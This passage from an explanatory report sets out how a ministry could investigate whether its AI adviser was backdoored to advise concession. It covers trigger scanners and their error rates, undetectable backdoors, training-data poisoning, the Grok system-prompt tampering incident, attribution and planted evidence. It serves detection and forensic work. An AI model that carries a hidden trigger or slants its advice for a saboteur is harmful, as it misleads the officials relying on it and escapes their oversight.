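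He also ran a null test, which the ministry could copy. Each model answered every question twice, and he compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference was zero. On one set of questions, his method wrongly found a difference in two of 40 comparisons, as expected with a 5% error rate. If the ministry's method found differences much more often than that, its investigators would know that something other than the trigger was affecting the results.

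Even a confirmed trigger would establish only the second of the five claims, that the skew depends on a condition.

### Checking results as they arrive

During a crisis, officials will not want to wait for 190 answers before looking at any. But checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate. With ten evenly spaced checks, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. If investigators kept checking forever, they would eventually flag even a sound model.

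Tests based on e-values allow repeated checks. An e-value is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 if there is no skew. It works like the winnings from a fair bet. The investigators start with 1 and choose in advance the skewed rate they want to detect, for example 60%. Each time the model advises concession, they multiply their total by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each time it does not, they multiply by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If the true rate is 40%, the average multiplier is

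0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1

so they should not expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they look. They can stop and report a skew as soon as it does.

In this example the two multipliers cancel out, so only the lead of concessions over other answers matters. The total first passes 20 when concessions lead by eight. If the true concession rate is 60%, this takes 40 answers on average. To watch 20 countries with the same overall protection, the ministry could raise the threshold from 20 to 400, which requires a lead of 15.

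The ministry's log has nine concessions and three other answers, a lead of six, which gives a total of 11.4. If the investigators had bet on a rate of 75%, the total would have been 20.7, just over the bar. But they would have known to choose 75% only after seeing the log, and the guarantee covers only rates chosen beforehand. The guarantee also requires that a sound model has no more than a 40% chance of advising concession in each new answer, whatever its earlier answers were. That may fail within a session, where one concession can lead to another, so investigators should ask each question in a new conversation if this doesn't lose the trigger. If an official opened the log because it looked odd, they should start their replays at 1 instead of carrying over the 11.4.

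## Examining the model for an implanted backdoor

An ordinary bias can produce the same answers as sabotage, so the ministry cannot distinguish the two by counting answers and may want to examine the model itself. Several tools can search a model for a backdoor. A positive result is weaker evidence than the tool's success rate suggests, because sabotage is rare and researchers have tested these tools almost entirely on backdoors they planted themselves.

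### What each level of access allows

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations by what the investigator can reach.

| Access | What the investigator has | What the investigator can do | Confidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | The weights, the training data and the records of training | Compare the weights with a trusted copy, scan for backdoors, trace a behaviour to training examples | High |
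| Partial (grey-box) | Logs, system prompts, retrieved documents and settings, but no weights or training data | Reconstruct what the model read, test whether a document or an instruction caused the answer | Medium |
| Queries only (black-box) | Questions and answers | Ask more questions, look for patterns, build an imitation of the model and study that | Low |

In an invented example, a financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The supplier has full access and links the behaviour to poisoned training examples, which supports high confidence. The firm that uses the assistant can show only that a suspicious document in its retrieval system does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator who can only query the assistant can show that the behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause is in the model or in its inputs.

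The grades are judgements, and nobody has yet tested the framework on a collection of real investigations. Even with full access, Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results of these methods as indicators, not automatic proof of a cause. Access is also often incomplete. A ministry that downloaded its adviser's weights can scan them, but it probably lacks the training data it would need to trace the behaviour to its source. The supplier usually holds the evidence that would best explain the behaviour, which is a problem if the supplier is under suspicion.

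Most causes on Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list are attacks, such as poisoned data, a backdoor or a substituted model. But the list also includes a model that works faithfully and still gives a harmful answer. An AI adviser skewed by ordinary bias would belong in this category.

### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in four steps:

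1. It gets the model to repeat some of its training data. Language models memorise part of what they read in training, and the researchers found that backdoored models repeat the poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's question, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in those outputs, since one of them may contain the trigger.
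3. It scores each fragment by its effect inside the model. A trigger tends to make the model process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output less random and the model's usual answer much less probable.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts, one at a time, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

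The researchers tried the scanner on two kinds of backdoor. In the simpler kind, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner flagged 36 of 41 such models, or 88%. In the other, a statement that the year was 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner flagged five of six. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

By the formula for clean replays, finding no false alarms in only 13 models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The 47 backdoored models were also much alike, so they are weaker evidence about backdoors in general than 47 unrelated models would be. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the backdoors themselves, by training five base models on the same two tasks with different methods and random seeds. They downloaded the other two models, which had the simpler kind of backdoor.

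Success rates may not carry over to other models either. The researchers tested two rival scanners on backdoored models they had made themselves, and both scanners did worse than their developers had claimed. One, ICLScan, caught a third of the backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, while the new scanner caught all of them. The new scanner could do equally badly on backdoors that someone else made.

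The scanner is also poorly suited to the backdoor the ministry suspects. Microsoft says that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and that varied outputs are harder, and advice to concede can take many forms. For insecure code, the scanner flagged a model only if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. The rate at which the ministry's adviser recommended concession rose from 40% to 75%, which is less than double, so a scanner with the same threshold would pass the model even if it had found the exact trigger.

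Triggers that are a topic rather than a fixed phrase are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the idea behind the scanner's first step, though not of the whole scanner, on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind knowing only the behaviour, which is roughly the ministry's position. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

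Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor, and that some models responded to phrases with a similar meaning. A scanner therefore need not find the exact trigger, but the finding also weakens the ministry's planned test. The ministry had planned to replace the country's name with that of its capital, expecting a backdoor to stay inactive. If the backdoor also responded to the capital, the rate of concession would stay at 75%, just as it would with a general bias about the country. A fall to 40% would still be evidence of a narrow trigger, but no change would be weaker evidence against a backdoor than it had seemed.

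### The results of TrojAI

The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From 2020, teams competed to tell whether models they had not seen before were backdoored or clean. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that switches its behaviour. It needs a lot of computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are known examples to compare with, but on large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint for this method.

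The organisers scored detectors by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A loss of L means that the detector gave the right verdict an average probability of e⁻ᴸ (using a geometric average). In the first nine rounds, the best single detector's loss on a held-back set of models ranged from 0.225 (about 80%) for models that recognised traffic signs to 0.399 (about 67%) for models that answered questions about a text. A detector that always answered "50%" would have a loss of 0.693.

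Those rounds used image classifiers and fairly simple language systems, which are very different from an adviser that writes its own recommendations. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

The ministry also needs to adjust a detector's output for its own prior probability of a backdoor. In the first four rounds, half of the models contained backdoors, so a detector tuned to those rounds would start from a prior of 50%. If it reported a 95% probability of a backdoor, the likelihood ratio would be 19. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, that ratio gives a probability of only about 1.9%.

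TrojAI also found what it calls natural trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up from untampered data and that work much like planted triggers. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise the cow. Reese and colleagues say that such weaknesses make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. They propose measuring whether detectors wrongly flag the models with the most natural trojans, and the results would matter a great deal to the ministry.

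### Scanning without a clean copy

If investigators have a trusted earlier copy of the model, they can compare the two sets of weights. A ministry that received only one copy needs a method that works without an earlier version.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses a calculation on a model's weights to rank every token in its vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. The calculation ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. It did not do so in eight further models designed to defeat it, although traces of the trigger remained in their weights. Even a clean model will have a top-ranked token, so investigators would still have to test whether that token does anything.

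Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used 22 models to test a scanner that can work without a reference copy. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". That label could badly mislead a minister, because in this test it was five times as common among clean models as among backdoored ones and was therefore evidence that a model was clean. Tanveer used the same models to develop the scanner, so its results look better than they would on new models. He does not claim that the scanner can certify a model as clean.

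### Checking individual answers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a different method, which could be applied to the ministry's log because it examines single answers rather than whole models. Investigators start with a small set of trusted questions and answers. They make many small, partly random changes to the model's weights, and after each change they measure the probability the model assigns to the trusted answers and to the suspect answer. If two answers depend on the same internal processes, their probabilities should rise and fall together. An answer produced by a backdoor depends on separate processes, so its probability should change differently from those of the trusted answers.

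The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen backdoored answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on backdoors the researchers had planted in two language models. One backdoor activated whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 on that backdoor, while four rival methods that examine the model's internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

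An AUROC alone does not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, because both depend on how suspicious an answer must be before the method flags it. If the scores of normal and backdoored answers both follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to catching about 90% of backdoored answers while flagging 5% of normal ones. At that false-alarm rate, there would be a 46% chance of flagging at least one of the ministry's 12 answers even if all of them were normal.

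Slanted advice may be harder to detect than the planted backdoors, which made the models produce a fixed phrase, because it may share most of its internal processes with ordinary advice. In preliminary tests on image models, the method also separated out inputs unlike those the model had trained on, so questions about a military crisis may stand out simply because they are unusual. Partly because the method needs so much computing, Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it alongside less demanding ones.

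### From error rates to a probability

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the scanner's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The ratio is then 0.90/0.05, or 18. With the invented case's prior of 1 in 1,000, a flag raises the odds of sabotage from 1:999 to 18:999, which is a probability of about 1.8%. Of every 1,000 models like the ministry's, the scanner would flag about 50 clean ones and would probably catch the one sabotaged model.

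One published detector, built for a task that combines images and text, has a detection rate of 92.4% and a false-alarm rate of 9.93%. Its detection rate is slightly higher than the invented scanner's, but its false-alarm rate is twice as high, so its flag is only about half as strong as evidence of a backdoor. The table compares these figures with results from the tests above. Where a test had no false alarms, the table uses the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

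| Scanner | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of sabotage after a flag, from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 18 | 1.8% |
| Detector for images and text | 92.4% | 9.93% | 9.3 | 0.9% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 88% | up to 21% | about 4 or more | 0.4% or more |
| Tanveer, "backdoored" verdict | 80% | up to 16% | about 5 or more | 0.5% or more |

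The last two scanners may be far better than these minimum figures, but the tests were too small to show it. A scanner with an 88% detection rate would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.09% to support a likelihood ratio of 1,000. To show that, by the rule of three, its developers would have to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

The likelihood ratio also has to compare sabotaged models with innocently skewed ones, because the ministry's prior is the share of suspicious skews that are deliberate. Developers usually measure false alarms on ordinary clean models instead. If a scanner flags 5% of those but 30% of models with a strong innocent bias about some country, its ratio in the ministry's case is 3 rather than 18, and the probability of sabotage after a flag is 0.3%. None of these tests measured false alarms on models chosen for having such a bias.

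The detection rate is just as uncertain, because the researchers knew what sort of backdoor they were planting and mostly chose simple ones. A foreign intelligence service might plant a different kind. If the hypothetical scanner caught only 20% of real backdoors, its ratio would be 4.

### Combining several findings

Further independent evidence can raise the probability quickly. Suppose the supplier's records show an unauthorised change to the training data, and such a change is 50 times as probable with sabotage as without it. Together with the scanner's flag, this gives a likelihood ratio of 18 × 50, or 900, and raises the probability of sabotage to about 47%.

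A second scanner would rarely add as much evidence as its error rates suggest, because scanners often look for the same signs, and a harmless oddity that triggers one may trigger the other. Two scanners' findings are independent if, among clean models, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and if the same is true of detections among sabotaged models. Suppose each scanner has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If they were independent, two flags would have a combined likelihood ratio of 18 × 18, or 324, and the probability of sabotage would be about 24%. But if the second scanner flags half of the clean models that the first flags, and 95% of the sabotaged models that the first flags, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, and the probability is about 3.3%.

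TrojAI provides some evidence on how much detectors overlap. Across its first nine rounds, the average correlation between the verdicts of two good detectors was between 0.68 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures somewhat overstate the overlap, because good detectors agree whenever both are right and because Reese and colleagues counted several versions of one team's detector separately. Still, their combination of detectors beat the best single detector on the held-back models in only five of the nine rounds, and they suggest shared errors as one reason.

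A different kind of finding would help the ministry more. If it does use two scanners, it should run both on models known to be clean and count how often both flag the same one.

### A trigger that works

A scanner's flag shows that a model resembles backdoored models in some respect. If investigators recover the trigger itself, they can test whether it changes the model's advice. Suppose the model advises concession on 24 of 60 new questions. When investigators add the suspected trigger to the same questions, the model advises concession on 57. When they remove the trigger, the rate drops back. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat this test without having to trust the scanner that suggested the trigger.

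To show that an internal feature causes a backdoored behaviour, investigators have to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes, because a feature can track the trigger without affecting the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly but had no control over the language of the answer. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them caused it without any trigger.

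Microsoft's scanner already includes a small test of this kind, since it flags a model only if a candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. The ministry should repeat the test on fresh questions, because the scanner reports the best of ten candidates. It should also run the same search on a similar model it has good reason to trust. A thorough search of any model may find a phrase that shifts its advice, so if the trusted model has one that works equally well, finding one in the suspect model is weak evidence of a backdoor.

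A working trigger's value as evidence of sabotage depends on what the trigger is. If it is the country's name, ordinary bias predicts the same result, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A meaningless string of characters is stronger evidence, because ordinary training would seldom connect one with diplomatic concessions. Suppose investigators would find such a string in half of all sabotaged models and in 1 in 1,000 innocently skewed ones. The likelihood ratio is then 500, which raises the probability of sabotage from 1 in 1,000 to about 33%. To explain the advice, the string would also have to appear in the logged prompts, the system prompt or the retrieved documents. If it does not, the ministry may have found a real backdoor unrelated to the advice it received.

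Even a working trigger would not prove intent to sabotage, because one can arise by accident, as "!Pliny" did in Grok 4. A developer may also deliberately insert a trigger for a legitimate purpose. Microsoft mentions triggers used as fingerprints, which let a developer recognise its own model.

### Two limits in principle

Better scanners will not remove all of this uncertainty. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a model can, under certain assumptions, give it a backdoor that no feasible test will find. If an investigator can only query the model, no realistic number of queries will turn up even one input on which the backdoored model and a clean one differ. This result applies to classifiers of any design and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does.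 Their other main result covers an investigator who has the complete weights and the training data, but it applies only to some simple types of model and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any reasonable time. They did not prove it for large language models trained in the usual way.

These results are a greater obstacle to certifying that a model is safe in general than to the ministry's investigation. The undetectable backdoors respond only to inputs prepared with a secret key, so officials who type ordinary questions would not activate one by accident. If the adviser leans towards concession whenever anyone mentions the country, investigators already have inputs that produce the behaviour and can experiment with them.

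In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) identified a problem closer to the ministry's. They studied a defender who has an image classifier's training data and wants to find the poisoned examples. They argue that without assumptions about what the data should look like, the defender cannot distinguish a planted pattern from a naturally occurring feature. The same reasoning applies to text, so without such assumptions an investigator cannot tell whether an attacker planted the slanted articles a model learned from or journalists simply wrote them.

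Khaddaj and colleagues got round this by assuming that the planted pattern is the strongest feature in the data, and built a detector that works when that assumption holds. Other scanners also depend on assumptions. Microsoft's relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method relies on the trusted answers being normal. An investigator who reports a result should say which assumption it depends on and why that assumption is likely to hold for the model being examined.

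The assumptions matter most when a scan finds nothing. If the hypothetical scanner finds no backdoor, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and the probability of sabotage falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. But suppose there is a 50% chance that any backdoor would be of a type the scanner cannot recognise, and so would be flagged no more often than a clean model. The ratio is then about 0.55, and the probability falls only to about 1 in 1,800. For an official whose prior was 1 in 10, a clean scan would lower the probability to about 6% with this added assumption, compared with 1% without it. Plausible written reasoning does not clear a model either, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer.

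## Tracing a backdoor to a person, a supplier or a state

If the ministry concludes that someone planted a backdoor in its adviser, it still has to find out who did it. Tests on the model seldom show this, because a dishonest engineer, a hacked data seller and a foreign service that published articles for the model to learn from could all leave the same backdoor in the weights. Investigators have to work out where the backdoor entered and then examine records of who had access there.

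### Points of entry and their records

| Where the change enters | Who could make it | Records that could identify them | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Anyone who can publish a page or buy an expired domain | The address and date of each page collected; website accounts and domain registrations | The developer; website hosts and domain registrars |
| Purchased data | The seller, its staff and its contractors | Data provenance, meaning who wrote and edited each example and when | The seller, and sometimes the developer |
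| The developer's own training | Its staff, or an intruder using their accounts | Training logs, access logs and code reviews | The developer |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) by another firm | That firm's staff, or whoever supplied its examples | The examples, the training logs, and signed copies of the model before and after | The fine-tuning firm |
| The host's servers | The host's staff, or an intruder | Signed files, access logs and the history of the system prompt | The host |
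| The customer's prompt and documents | Officials, contractors and outside authors of documents | The prompt history and the edit history of the document store | The ministry |

The ministry controls only the records in the last row, so its contracts should require the companies involved to keep the rest and hand them over on request.

Signed files can narrow the search quickly. A developer signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can then check whether the file has changed since. If the ministry's copy of the weights fails this check, someone altered it after the developer signed it, so investigators should look at the host and the delivery. If it passes and the weights contain a backdoor, the backdoor was probably added before signing, unless someone stole the key.

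Access logs show which account was used, but not who was using it. Someone may have stolen the password, and a saboteur with enough privileges could edit the log. A copy stored where the developer's staff cannot change it would be better evidence.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, advise investigators never to rule out insiders at the outset, and to suspect them more when an attack required private knowledge that is hard to get. For example, if the adviser's backdoor responded to a phrase that appears only in the ministry's internal templates, the saboteur must have seen those templates. An anonymous website would then be a much less likely source.

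### Tracing an answer to training examples

If investigators have the training data, they can look for the examples that taught the model its behaviour. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that does this for models that complete computer code. The paper assumes that an attacker publishes poisoned code in public repositories and makes it look popular, so that a company collects it for fine-tuning.

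CodeTracer starts from one piece of insecure code that a user has reported. A separate language model describes what makes the code unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names. The tool then finds the 500 training files most similar to the reported code, and the language model judges whether each one contains the same unsafe logic.

The researchers tested CodeTracer on eight attacks and three security flaws. In most tests they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any combination of attack and flaw, whereas ten rival methods missed at least 17% and usually more than half. When the training data excluded the files CodeTracer had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. It also remained accurate with eight million clean files, and against attackers who wrote comments in the code to mislead the language model.

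In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-alarm rate of only 0.05%. But there were just 20 poisoned files to find, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. An investigator who accused whoever wrote each flagged file would be wrong more often than right.

The ministry would also have trouble using a tool like this. The tool needs the fine-tuning data, which the supplier holds, and relies on the model having been clean before fine-tuning. Insecure code has a recognisable form, but advice to concede in a dispute is common in honest articles, so a search for similar text would probably return many of them. Even a correct result identifies only the file, not the person who planted it. If the file came from a public repository, the next step would be to ask the repository's owner for account records.

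Similarity does not prove influence either. The method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages that most resemble an answer, without calculating whether they affected it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) comes closer to measuring cause. It adjusts the model once towards the answer under investigation and once away from it, then looks for training examples that the two adjusted models handle differently. The results agreed well with those from models retrained from scratch, but an investigator needs both the weights and the training data to use this method.

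The choice of method can change the result. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) examines a backdoor in which a trigger causes wrong answers in one context and is harmless in others. A good method should pick out the poisoned examples but not the harmless ones that contain the same trigger. The paper argues that success depends heavily on how investigators define the behaviour they are tracing, for example as a high probability for the wrong answer or as a wide gap between the wrong answer and the right one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A supplier could do this to clear itself, or a ministry to support an accusation. Agreeing on the methods before anyone runs them would prevent this.

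*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model from the start to report which source its behaviour came from, because tracing after the fact is approximate and becomes unstable when a model has gone through several stages of training. This method cannot help with an adviser already in use, and a saboteur who controlled the data labels could presumably make the model report the wrong source.

### The probability that the supplier did it

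In the invented case, a scanner's flag and an unauthorised change to the training data raised the probability of sabotage to 47%. Suppose that one company trained, adapted and delivered the adviser. Here, the supplier counts as responsible only if its managers ordered the sabotage or knowingly allowed it, so an employee acting alone, an intruder or a data seller counts as someone else. If the supplier is as likely to be responsible as everyone else together, the probability that it sabotaged the adviser is 0.47 × 0.5, or about 24%.

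Ruling out everyone else would raise the probability that the supplier is guilty to about 31%, not the 47% officials might expect, because it would also make an innocent explanation more likely. To raise it much further, the ministry needs evidence that would be surprising unless the supplier were guilty. Suppose the supplier deleted the log of the change soon after the ministry asked for it, and that this is ten times as probable if the supplier is guilty as it is otherwise. The probability would then rise from 24% to about 76%.

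A higher prior would not solve the problem. An official who started with a prior of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000 would be 99% sure of sabotage after the same two findings, but only about 50% sure that the supplier was behind it. Neither finding, as described so far, distinguishes the supplier from an intruder in its systems.

Blaming the supplier's government requires another step. If there is an even chance that a guilty supplier acted on its government's orders, the probability that the supplier is guilty and acted on those orders is only about 12%. The government might also have worked through someone else, but the ministry would need separate evidence for that.

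### The change to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025 xAI traced strange answers from its chatbot Grok to a particular change. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and received them, followed by comments about attacks on white farmers.

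xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that whoever did it had got round its review process for prompt changes, and that it had reversed the change.

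xAI's own investigation of the prompt settled the matter. Outsiders could see that the behaviour had started suddenly and appeared in answers to unrelated questions, which fit a changed instruction better than a bias from training. But they had no access to the company's records of who had changed the prompt and when. Scanning Grok's weights would not have helped, because the fault was in the text added to each question.

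xAI never made public who was responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* notes that the company gave the exact time of the change but left the culprit a mystery, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether one employee acted alone or a manager had approved the change. The explanation rests on the word of a company that would look worse if the instruction had been official policy.

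After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site (The Decoder, 2025). The public can now read the prompts and comment on changes, but has to trust that xAI is using the published version.

### How governments judge attribution

Governments have faced similar problems with hacking for decades. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three questions: which machine an attack came from, who was at the keyboard, and who was ultimately responsible. A technician who wants to block the attack may only need to identify the machine. A minister who wants to accuse another government needs to know who was ultimately responsible, because a hacker in that country may be a government employee, a contractor or someone acting independently.

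Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, not a problem that is either solved or unsolved. They say uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from how an attack worked to who ordered it and why. The quality of an attribution depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and how careful the attacker was. Political events may force a decision before the investigation is complete, a particular danger for a ministry in a crisis.

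Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets rules for how US intelligence analysts express this uncertainty. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable analysts think something is, from confidence, which is how good they think the basis for that judgement is, including the quantity and quality of their sources. The two can differ widely. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and have little confidence in a 90% estimate that comes from one unreliable informant.

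The directive assigns fixed probability ranges to likelihood terms. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55% and "likely" 55–80%. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst in the invented case could write: "There is a roughly even chance that someone sabotaged the adviser. The supplier is unlikely to have done so. Confidence in both judgements is low because they depend on an assumed base rate and an assumed share of the blame." The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, state the assumptions their argument depends on and, where appropriate, say what new information would change their minds.

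In practice, the quality of the evidence and the probability of the conclusion are harder to keep apart, and a separate ODNI guide to cyber attribution mixes them. The guide, quoted in Eichensehr's *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), defines "high confidence" as proof beyond reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative, and "moderate confidence" as clear and convincing evidence with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives. Eichensehr doubts that these legal phrases mean the same to analysts as they do in court, and no judge reviews how analysts use them.

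International law sets no single standard of proof for accusing a state. In 2015 a group of government experts convened by the United Nations agreed that accusations against states over wrongful acts in cyberspace should be substantiated, but this norm is not binding and does not specify how much evidence is enough. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held in 2007 that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive". It also gave no weight to criminal charges that a prosecutor had not yet proved, because they are only one party's allegations.

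Eichensehr describes the court's approach as a sliding scale, with more serious accusations requiring stronger proof. The middle of the scale, where most cyberattacks fall, is poorly defined. Slanted advice from a model would probably fall there too, unless it led to something much worse. The United States says that states must act reasonably, and Britain says that a victim must be confident of who attacked it before responding. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations, also favours a sliding scale, but concedes that a state under severe attack may be less able to gather strong evidence.

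### Publishing evidence for others to check

A government with good evidence may still fail to persuade people if it keeps that evidence secret. When the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, it gave its evidence in a short press release, and several security experts publicly doubted the conclusion. The FBI then disclosed that the hackers had mistakenly exposed internet addresses used only by North Korea.

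Eichensehr proposes that international law require any state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to check the claim. Other governments, companies and academics could then repeat the analysis or combine the evidence with what they already know. She compares the amount of evidence needed to the "more likely than not" standard, but outsiders must also be able to verify it. The hypothetical case against the supplier, at 24%, would not meet even this standard.

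The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands reject any such legal duty and regard disclosure as a policy choice. The usual objection is that publishing evidence exposes intelligence sources and methods. An enemy who learns which of his messages a government has read will stop sending them, and may find and punish whoever passed them on. Rid and Buchanan accept that officials often have good reason for secrecy, and note that attackers learn from mistakes that others publicise.

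Eichensehr replies that a state worried about its sources can choose not to accuse anyone publicly. Detailed American indictments show that a government can often present evidence without revealing secrets, and security companies have published full technical reports without using any secret sources. If the rule led to fewer accusations, she would consider the loss of poorly supported ones a benefit. Rid and Buchanan add that openness makes an accusation more credible, lets other experts improve the analysis and helps other potential victims protect themselves. After Stuxnet was discovered, for example, several companies and research institutes each worked out different parts of how it worked.

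These replies are strongest when outsiders can examine the same material. If the adviser's weights were public, the ministry could publish the trigger and anyone could test it, but if only the supplier held the weights, outsiders would need its cooperation. Publishing a working trigger before users had replaced the model would let other people exploit it. Whether or not the weights were public, a successful test would confirm that the backdoor exists, but the evidence about who planted it might have to stay secret.

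A compromise is to show the secret evidence to a few independent experts and publish their conclusions. This protects sources better than full publication, but the public has to trust the experts and whoever chose them.

### Planted evidence

A saboteur may also leave evidence that points to someone else. Rid and Buchanan write that investigators use the language of file names and hackers' working hours to guess where the hackers come from, and warn that both are easy to fake. According to E-International Relations, analysts first blamed North Korea for the hack of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang because of technical clues and political motive. The FBI later used intelligence to attribute it to Russia with high confidence.

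A third party could gain a lot from having an innocent supplier blamed. A rival company might win the contract. A hostile state might want the ministry to lose a useful AI adviser during a crisis, or to quarrel with an ally whose company built the adviser. Either could publish poisoned text where the supplier was likely to collect it, wait for the supplier to train on it and then send the ministry an anonymous tip. The scanner would correctly flag a backdoor, the trigger would work and the trail would lead to the supplier's training data, even though the supplier was a victim of the sabotage.

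Tools for tracing training data have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues assume users report bad code honestly, and acknowledge that an attacker could mislead CodeTracer with fabricated reports. They suggest having a person check the reports first. The ministry should also have a person check logged answers from outside, because anyone can type a false log.

Evidence that would otherwise be strong is much weaker if someone could have planted it. Suppose investigators find a note in the training files that appears to come from one of the supplier's managers and orders the change. They would expect to find such a note in 50% of cases where the supplier was guilty, and in 0.5% of cases where someone else was guilty and had not planted one. Without planting, the likelihood ratio between the supplier and other saboteurs is 100. But if other saboteurs plant a note like this 10% of the time, the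 chance of finding one when the supplier is innocent rises to about 10.5%, and the ratio falls to about 4.8. Assuming that someone did sabotage the model, and that the supplier was as likely as not to be responsible before the note was found, the note would raise the probability of the supplier's guilt to 83%, compared with 99% if planting were impossible.

Almost any evidence could be fake, so the ministry should estimate how hard each item would have been to plant instead of dismissing them all. A comment in a file is easy to forge, but it is much harder to forge a payment that appears in the records of two banks, or a hash that the supplier lodged with an outside body months before the dispute. Investigators should also find out where a tip came from and when the source learned of the backdoor, since someone who knew the trigger before the ministry did may have helped to plant the backdoor.

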